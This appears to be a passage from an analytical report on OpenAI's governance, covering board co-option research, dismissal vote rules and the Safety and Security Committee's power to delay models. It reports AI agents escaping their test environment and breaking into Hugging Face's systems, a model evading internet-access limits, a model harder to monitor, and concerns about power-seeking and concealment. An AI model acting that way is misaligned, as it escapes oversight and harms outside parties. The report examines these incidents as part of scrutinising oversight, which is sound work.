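The new directors had also just watched their predecessors dismiss a chief executive and lose their seats within a week, which gave them reason to avoid doing the same. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal and wrote that the new members were pressing the company harder for investor returns. A chief executive who knows that his board will never dismiss him has less reason to accept its advice on a launch.

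A board can also reverse management's decisions, a milder step than dismissal. In December 2023, a month after the crisis, OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, which let management decide on releases but gave directors "the right to reverse decisions", as Gizmodo reported. The old directors could already have ordered a delay under their general authority, but the framework put the new board's power in writing and listed risks for directors to ask about.

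The board's expertise changed more visibly. Of the directors who left, Toner studied AI policy and Sutskever was co-leading OpenAI's research on controlling future systems. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes the replacements as "mostly drawn from the heights of government and the tech sector". Such directors may be better than their predecessors at running a proper investigation or demanding complete board papers, both of which the 2023 board had struggled with, but they are less likely to notice that a test for dangerous abilities was too easy. Kolter could notice this, having shown with several colleagues in 2023 how to automatically generate strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. His appointment restored technical safety knowledge to the board after about nine months, although he was only one of nine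 directors when he joined.

The appointments may also have resulted from OpenAI's plans rather than caused them. A week after Ogunlesi joined, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a project to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. A company about to borrow and build on that scale would want a director who had financed airports and power plants, even without the 2023 board crisis.

Investors attached conditions to their money. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and Gioino reports that the sum would turn into debt unless the company restructured into a more traditional business whose shareholders could earn unlimited profits. Reuters reported that OpenAI had two years to do so. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* says investors might also get board seats under the new structure. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40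 billion round, but the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

These terms are good evidence of pressure on the board. The directors could still vote against restructuring, but OpenAI would then have had to repay or replace billions of dollars while it was losing money. The published terms do not mention any model or launch date. They affect releases indirectly, because investors were paying for rapid growth and a delay puts that growth at risk.

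### What happens when the chief executive predates his directors

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, tested whether directors are easier on a chief executive who was already in office when they joined the board. They call such directors co-opted, regardless of who nominated them or whether they count as independent. A board's co-option is the fraction of its directors who are co-opted.

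The sample covered the roughly 1,500 American companies in three Standard & Poor's indices between 1996 and 2010, which gave about 18,000 yearly observations. Average co-option was 0.47. The average board had 69% independent directors, but only about half of those had joined before the chief executive took office.

The main test measured how much a bad year for the share price raised the chance that the chief executive would be forced out. It compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for factors including company size, the chief executive's tenure and the share of independent directors. Poor returns made a forced departure more likely on a board with average co-option, with an estimated sensitivity of −1.33. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, at about 0.79, the sensitivity weakened by almost two thirds, to −0.48. On a fully co-opted board it was −0.09, so returns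 made hardly any difference.

The share of independent directors had no significant effect on this sensitivity. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors, while those who joined earlier were more likely to punish poor returns. Companies with a larger share of co-opted directors also spent more on buildings and equipment and paid their chief executives more, without tying the pay more closely to performance.

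The study has weak points. Companies rarely admit to dismissing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. This misses older chief executives who were pushed out and wrongly includes younger ones who left for better jobs. The comparison within companies also excluded every company that had no forced departure, which left 2,152 observations. And successful chief executives stay longer and so outlast more directors, which could produce some of the pattern without any loyalty from directors. The results mostly held when the researchers removed the part of co-option that tenure explains, and when they looked at companies that had to appoint more independent directors under stock exchange rules of 2002, which raised co-option for reasons unrelated to performance.

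OpenAI's board changed a great deal by this measure. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and only one of the six directors in November 2023 had joined after that, which gives a co-option of 0.17. In January 2025 eight of the ten had, which gives 0.8, almost exactly the level at which the study found sensitivity to be two thirds lower. Counting only directors who joined after Altman's return excludes Taylor and Summers and lowers the figure to 0.6, still above the average.

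Toner, the only co-opted director on OpenAI's board in 2023, is a counterexample, since she became one of Altman's firmest opponents. Joining later makes deference more likely on average, but it doesn't reliably predict how an individual director will act. The study is also about share prices, and a board that tolerates poor returns may not tolerate poor safety testing. A loyal board gives a chief executive more freedom either to rush a model or to hold one back while investors complain.

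Later research on co-option is similarly divided, as the review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that companies with co-opted boards innovate more, apparently because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a project fails. This is good in most industries, but at a frontier lab some of those projects carry risks for people outside the company. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) finds that co-opted boards adopt more rules that shield a company from takeover, which removes a threat that would otherwise discipline its managers.

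In February 2025, Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets OpenAI's nonprofit controlled. As a defence, OpenAI's directors considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights in the restructured company, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*. These rights would protect the managers from an unwelcome buyer, but also the nonprofit's control over the business, so it would be unfair to treat the plan as simple self-protection.

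### The vote needed to dismiss Altman

In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly made its chief executive harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. According to this account, the new bylaws require a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors for dismissal. Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

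With eight non-employee directors, a two-thirds requirement means that dismissing Altman takes six votes, rather than the five needed for a simple majority. Three directors could then block his dismissal, instead of four. The effect depends on the size of the board. With seven non-employee directors, the requirement rises from four votes to five, but with six it stays at four.

The last case may have been the real one. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter and so a weak source on company law, reports that the Group had eight directors in May 2026, seven of them with votes. If Altman was one of the seven, the other six were non-employees, and he would have needed the support of three of them to block his removal. But the newsletter says he needed only two directors besides himself. That would be correct if removal required two thirds of all seven voting directors, including Altman, but the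 newsletter says the rule excludes employees.

Excluding employees from the vote makes it easier to dismiss the chief executive, since he can't vote to keep his own job. Under the reported rule, only the three outside directors on the 2023 board would have voted, and two of them could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever.

Shopifreaks also notes that just over a third of S&P 500 companies still had supermajority rules in 2024. The comparison is doubtful because such rules usually govern shareholder votes on matters like mergers and charter changes. Requiring a supermajority of directors to dismiss a chief executive is a less common protection.

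The OpenAI Foundation can get around the two-thirds requirement for removing Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms the Foundation's authority to appoint and remove every director of the Group. If five of the Group's eight non-employee directors wanted to remove Altman, they would be one vote short. If the Foundation then removed one of his three supporters from the Group's board, they would be five of seven, which is more than two thirds. If the Foundation's board consisted of the original eight and Altman, the five would also be a majority there and could remove the supporter themselves, provided that decision needs only an ordinary majority.

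So the rule delays a determined majority more than it blocks one, but the delay could be decisive. The directors would have to remove a colleague publicly before they could act against Altman, which would give him time to rally support. In 2023 he needed only five days. When Altman explained in testimony why he had not trusted Musk with control, he said that OpenAI's founders did not think one person should be in charge of artificial general intelligence, and that in his experience founders rarely give up power over a successful company (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

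### Whether OpenAI became less cautious

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a faster model that could also speak and interpret images, on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had limited safety testing to about a week to meet the date, and had planned the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. By contrast, it had spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

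The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because GPT-4 was a large advance whose abilities were unknown, while GPT-4o was much closer in ability to a model the public had used for a year. But testing times stayed short as the models improved. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, a more capable reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is plausible for routine checks, which a computer can repeat thousands of times, but less convincing for abilities that testers find by experimenting for weeks.

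In May 2024, the month OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the leaders of its Superalignment team, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. The company had created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported that the team never received it. Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" and said that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

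Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do. In a joint post, he and Brockman said it would be acceptable to delay releases if OpenAI needed longer to meet its safety standard. Within days, the company announced the board's Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for much more capable AI, ended in autumn 2024. Its head, Miles Brundage, left that October, saying that he wanted more freedom to publish and that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready. Rosie Campbell, a team member, testified about the team's end as a witness for Musk in *Musk v. Altman*. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as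 those they replaced. The company offered team members the chance to find other roles, but she left because she saw none in which she could continue the work she wanted to do. She told the jury that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve "without that kind of work being done".

Campbell saw the changes from inside, so her account of the team's end is good evidence. Her concern about the directors is a reasonable inference from their careers, but she did not describe a decision that their inexperience affected. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI needs enormous computing power, which OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft, but said the mission did not necessarily require it. Many of her former colleagues would disagree, arguing that a lab without the most capable models has little influence over how others build them.

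In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

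One argument for this clause is that a single company's restraint prevents little harm if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. But OpenAI would be judging a competitor's safeguards while losing customers to that competitor, and every lab that adopted the same clause could lower its standards in response to the others. The clause would also make it harder for a director who wanted to delay a model to argue that the written policy required it.

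Gioino points to another change of wording. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 gives its mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", dropping the word "safely" from the previous version. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argues that without it "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable" for safety. OpenAI said the new wording serves the same goal. Its public charter of 2018 states the mission in almost the same words, so the edit is weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed under the new directors.

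OpenAI also held products back in these years. In March 2024 it demonstrated a tool that could imitate a voice from a 15-second recording, but did not release it widely because it could be used for fraud. That June it postponed GPT-4o's voice feature, partly to improve how the model refused certain content. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It had launched the update even though some testers had sensed that something was off. In July 2025 Altman delayed a model that outsiders would be able to download and modify, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests, and the company released it in August. OpenAI did not credit the directors with any of these decisions in its announcements.

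### Competition, revenue and the board

Factors other than the board could explain much of this record. Google, whose parent company had no comparable board upheaval, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report only weeks later. Since both labs hurried despite having such different boards, competition is a likelier common cause. OpenAI's revenue also grew quickly, so each week of delay cost it more in 2025 than in 2023. Its models had also become more capable, which made them riskier but more valuable to customers.

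The old board's record supports the same conclusion. ChatGPT launched, and Microsoft ran its unreviewed test in India, while Toner and McCauley had seats. After 2023, testing got shorter, and the people most likely to object were leaving the company as well as the board. The new directors either permitted these changes or did not know enough to stop them.

Schizer told the jury that the nonprofit gave up significant value in two deals, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 and the 2025 restructuring, without properly evaluating what it got in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. The first deal came under the old board and the second under its replacement. If Schizer is right, the nonprofit was already bargaining badly before the new board took over.

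Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his total fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000. Schizer was only assuming that the accusation about a skipped safety review was true, but sworn testimony partly supports it. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review.

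### Does profit pressure outlast the structure?

Several legal scholars think that replacing the directors mattered less than the financial incentives around them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* starts from an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company at a premium and plans to raise its profits by polluting. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but accepts the money because a single vote won't decide the outcome. The directors expect this, so they make the company pollute first, to keep the share price high and the bidder away. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift".

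OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to be immune to pressure for profit because it had no shareholders who could sell it or vote out its directors. The chapter argues that this did not protect the board from "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as shareholders do and can also halt the company by leaving. OpenAI created them by paying its scarce engineers partly in equity and giving Microsoft a share of future profits in return for cash and computing power. Employees' equity nearly tripled in value in about a year. When the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, they confronted employees and Microsoft at once.

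This explains November 2023 better than weak-willed directors do. It also implies that a new board with perfect safety credentials would face the same staff and suppliers. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, also doubted in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that unconventional corporate structures could reliably contain the profit motive. Verfassungsblog (2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns, which was 100 times their investment.

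The chapter considers two remedies. A lab could award employees more shares if it met safety targets, with an outside referee judging the results. But safety is hard to measure, and harm from today's research may appear long after employees have received the shares. A lab could also raise money through bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its mission, or that would turn into shares if it abandoned that mission. But few investors would buy them in the amounts a frontier lab needs. The chapter concludes that the public should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements if it believes AI is dangerous.

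Employees do not always push for profit. Leike and others resigned over safety and said so publicly, at some risk to their wealth. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and dropped the terms after Vox reported them. The terms had let OpenAI use equity to keep its critics quiet, which supports the chapter's argument, but some of them spoke anyway. In September 2026 OpenAI decided to hold back its latest model, so the profit motive has not prevented every delay.

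In a paper whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard warn of the opposite danger, that OpenAI and Anthropic take investors' money and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They found one precedent, the ice cream brand Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 the brand announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

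The argument is a fair warning about directors who answer to nobody, and the 2023 dismissal fits it quite well because the directors acted for the mission and ended up with less influence over it. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to give investors the final say at a lab, since most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not investors.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites evidence that foundation-owned companies, which are common in parts of Europe, keep to their purpose better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. OpenAI reduced that separation in October 2025, when most of the Foundation's directors also joined the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves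 only on the Foundation's board.

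## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to delay a model

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has clearer authority over launches than any other group of directors at OpenAI. It is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board and can stop a release without the two-thirds vote needed to dismiss Sam Altman. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice, released a model it rated critical for cybersecurity risk, and held back that model's successor. Very little is publicly known about the committee's role in these events.

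### From advisers to overseers

The board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned. The directors on it were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, according to OpenAI (2024). The other five members were employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

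The original committee could only advise, and it was hardly independent, since Altman was one of its nine members and five others worked for him. But those five knew from their daily work which tests staff had run and which they had cut short.

In September 2024 the board reduced the safety committee to four outside directors, with Kolter as chair alongside D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the employees left. The directors set out the committee's powers in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September, which Altman, as a director, must have signed. OpenAI had not published that document two years later, when Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, asked for its release.

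The new committee was more independent but had less direct knowledge of the work, and Kolter was its only AI safety researcher.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's restructuring gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say over the committee. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so both could have challenged the plan in court. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It dropped that proposal after both offices intervened. In October 2025, the offices agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for a list of commitments. Delaware published its list in a statement. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI, and a San Francisco court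 would decide any dispute over it.

The committee kept its powers and stayed with the nonprofit. Under the memorandum, the Foundation and OpenAI Group must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model passes the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. So if OpenAI relaxed its requirements under the framework's clause on competitors, Kolter's committee could still block a release.

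The committee's power over training is less clear. It oversees both the development and deployment of OpenAI's models, which suggests that it could order a pause in training. But the most severe measure mentioned in either state's document is halting a release, and the contract that might settle the question is not public. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter.

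Under the agreements, OpenAI Group's directors may also consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Directors of a PBC usually balance these interests. OpenAI Group's directors therefore cannot lawfully approve a model with serious safety problems to avoid upsetting investors with a delay.

Under this rule, directors can still vote for a quick launch as long as their motive isn't to benefit investors. A director might sincerely believe that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful competitors, and that staying ahead takes revenue. She could then vote to launch quickly for reasons that sound commercial and still comply. An outsider would have trouble proving that she was really thinking of the investors.

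Both states also wanted some directors to have no duties to the business. The committee's chair cannot join the Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its members. Delaware required at least two directors, including the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. California requires the chair and "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) to serve only there. If "current" means in office in October 2025, OpenAI had to take an existing director off the Group's board and could not comply just by recruiting someone new.

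These rules allow the other committee members to serve on both boards, and all three of Kolter's original colleagues do. The Foundation's board can also change the committee's members, and most of its directors also govern the business. OpenAI must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require advance notice of changes to the committee's membership. Delaware is entitled to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover the removal of a chair.

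Critics disagreed about how much the commitments were worth. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not respond to a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

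### What Kolter told the jury

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 is the best answer to Weissman. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the committee had met no pushback. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

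This is good evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. Kolter had a reason to make it sound effective, since he chairs it and OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that its nonprofit had failed at oversight. But he was under oath, and he made a specific claim that could be checked against OpenAI's records.

It is not public which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. His testimony is consistent with either a two-day wait to repeat a test or a two-month wait for new safeguards. It also gives no basis for matching his two requests to delays that OpenAI announced, such as the delay of the downloadable model in July 2025. It is unclear whether managers would have waited without the requests.

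Kolter also described the committee as making requests, although it has the power to give orders. The lack of pushback may mean that managers accept its authority, or that it has only asked for delays that caused them little trouble. One case in which the committee overruled managers who wanted to launch would be stronger evidence of its power than two requests that managers accepted.

The informal delays may have had more effect than the formal ones. Managers who expect the committee to ask for missing data have a reason to collect it before the review, and a count of delays would miss any problems they fix before then. This works only if committee members know what to ask for, which is a good argument for a chair with Kolter's background.

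Kolter told the jury that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, in teams that cover guardrails and testing, preparedness, alignment, model policy and other areas. He said other teams had taken over some of the research of the disbanded Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. The committee can draw on this large staff, but these employees work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews.

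Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain infers that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. That may be unfair, since Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers. His description was still strange, because the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

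### The Hugging Face incident

The hardest test of the 2025 agreements came in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities rather than during a launch. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents (copies of the models working through tasks on their own) took part.

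Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, describes several points in the weeks before the attack when OpenAI could have prevented it. In May a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another, but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only once Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

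These decisions all concerned safety and security, so they fell within the committee's remit. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

Most likely, the directors did not know about the warnings. The staff who handled the warnings did not think them serious enough to stop the tests, so they would have seen little reason to alert a board committee. If so, the committee's legal powers made no difference, because it could not ask for data about a problem it had never heard of. It would be much worse for the committee if directors knew and let the tests continue, but there is no public evidence that they did.

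OpenAI's written policies were also weaker on the development and internal use of models. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers models even if only employees use them, but in May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and with the European code of practice. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain found that the second policy applies largely to models available outside the company, and that it omits the commitment to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of risk. The commitments that OpenAI could most easily be fined for breaking therefore do the least to prevent an accident during testing.

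### Two pauses and two models

In August OpenAI paused part of its training and testing. It suspected that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI required stricter security before the work could continue. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later.

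The release is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. The framework had no safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra critical without updating the framework, and was devising safeguards as it needed them, including isolated test environments, additional monitoring and better protection against theft of the model. In August OpenAI had promised new safeguards and a revised framework.

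The improvised safeguards may have been adequate, but directors reviewing Astra would have had no agreed standard to compare them with and would have had to rely more than usual on managers' judgment. Not For Private Gain also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had used a technique that made Astra smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Because the committee can halt a release even if the framework permits it, Astra was probably the most important model the committee has had the chance to stop. There is no clear public account of what the committee was told or what it decided.

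The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay on 30 November, described the pause as a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has not shown how large that disadvantage was, but competitors continued their most advanced work during those 11 days, so the pause was clearly not just symbolic.

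On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont does not attribute the decision to any director or board committee.

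The available evidence suggests that managers made these decisions on the advice of staff. The committee may have contributed more than this evidence shows, for example by asking for the data that exposed a problem. But managers had their own reasons to be cautious. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed the company, Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's president was due at the White House the day after the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement. A lab with a passive board might have made the same decisions under this pressure.

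OpenAI's later description of its process leaves the committee's role unclear. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Under this process, the company's decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. In 2024 OpenAI had promised more firmly that its leaders would brief the committee on major releases. The looser wording lets managers choose which decisions the directors see, though this could be harmless, since a process with so many reviews will produce some decisions too small to need the directors' attention.

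Reviews during training could still give the committee more influence than it had before. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. If the committee received such a document before each large run, it could object months before anyone set a launch date.

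### An alarmed director joins

On 9 September 2026, between the Astra release and the second pause, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. Christiano helped develop the now standard method of training language models on human ratings of their answers. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and is a technology adviser to the US government. He joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the Group's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

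A day later, he published a statement that was unusual for a new director. He wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

His main concern was the automation of AI research. He thinks AI systems that design better AI systems could make more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in the almost ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Reinforcement learning might also teach models to seek power and hide what they are doing. If a superintelligent system were built without much better alignment, he expects that people would permanently lose control of it and that most people could die as a result. He acknowledged that the evidence on how fast automated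 research would go is uncertain.

Christiano wanted developers to strengthen their safety measures, slow down when necessary and share evidence about risks. He said he had joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the danger if it "rises to the occasion". He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and asked the world to judge OpenAI and its competitors by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

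By his own standard, the appointment is not yet evidence of restraint. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks after he joined, but no public evidence connects him with the decision. He clearly adds expertise. Kolter no longer has to judge technical claims alone, and managers will find it harder to dismiss an objection as one person's view when there is a second specialist. The new director is one of nine co-opted directors among the Foundation's eleven, but he is unlikely to be deferential.

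### Three researchers write to the board

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. All three had publicly expressed alarm about the direction of AI development or about OpenAI.

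OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person. The OpenAI researchers deny leaking and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Wang says OpenAI told her she lost her job because she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the company to remove it, and she reported at once that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake.

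They addressed an open letter to OpenAI's board members, the committee and two other bodies. thezvi reproduces its three recommendations: that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outsiders.

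OpenAI's research leaders, rather than its directors, wrote the company's reply of 9 October. They said that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They agreed that monitoring mattered and needed an industry-wide commitment, and they promised to name the outside assessors within weeks, according to the text in Financial Express.

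Neither side has published enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Model designs are among a lab's most valuable secrets, and a security team would worry about disappearing messages to an outsider. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the additional breach of trust was, and all three had been pressing the company on safety.

The letter says Balesni had coordinated his work on monitoring with board members as well as executives, and had received support from them. At least some directors were therefore learning about a safety problem from a researcher who worked on it, which the committee badly needs because it depends on managers' briefings. Whoever is right about the dismissals, they may make other employees hesitate to contact directors. thezvi recalls the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI used a pretext to dismiss him after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI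 has denied that those concerns were the reason.

OpenAI acted on the first recommendation on 16 November, when it announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

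Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but several researchers think the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

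Even this limited access could help the committee. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which has outside evaluators report to an independent committee of the board. If OpenAI chooses the SSC as that committee, Kolter and Christiano will receive findings that managers did not write. But evaluators who cannot talk freely with staff are unlikely to hear about the kind of early warning that people at OpenAI misjudged in June.

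### What critics asked for and what has changed

Not For Private Gain's most serious complaint is that the committee lacks the capacity to oversee the business. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help with oversight. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive. Part-time directors can review a finished model a few times a year, but they cannot follow thousands of tests and training runs, including the one in which the Hugging Face incident began.

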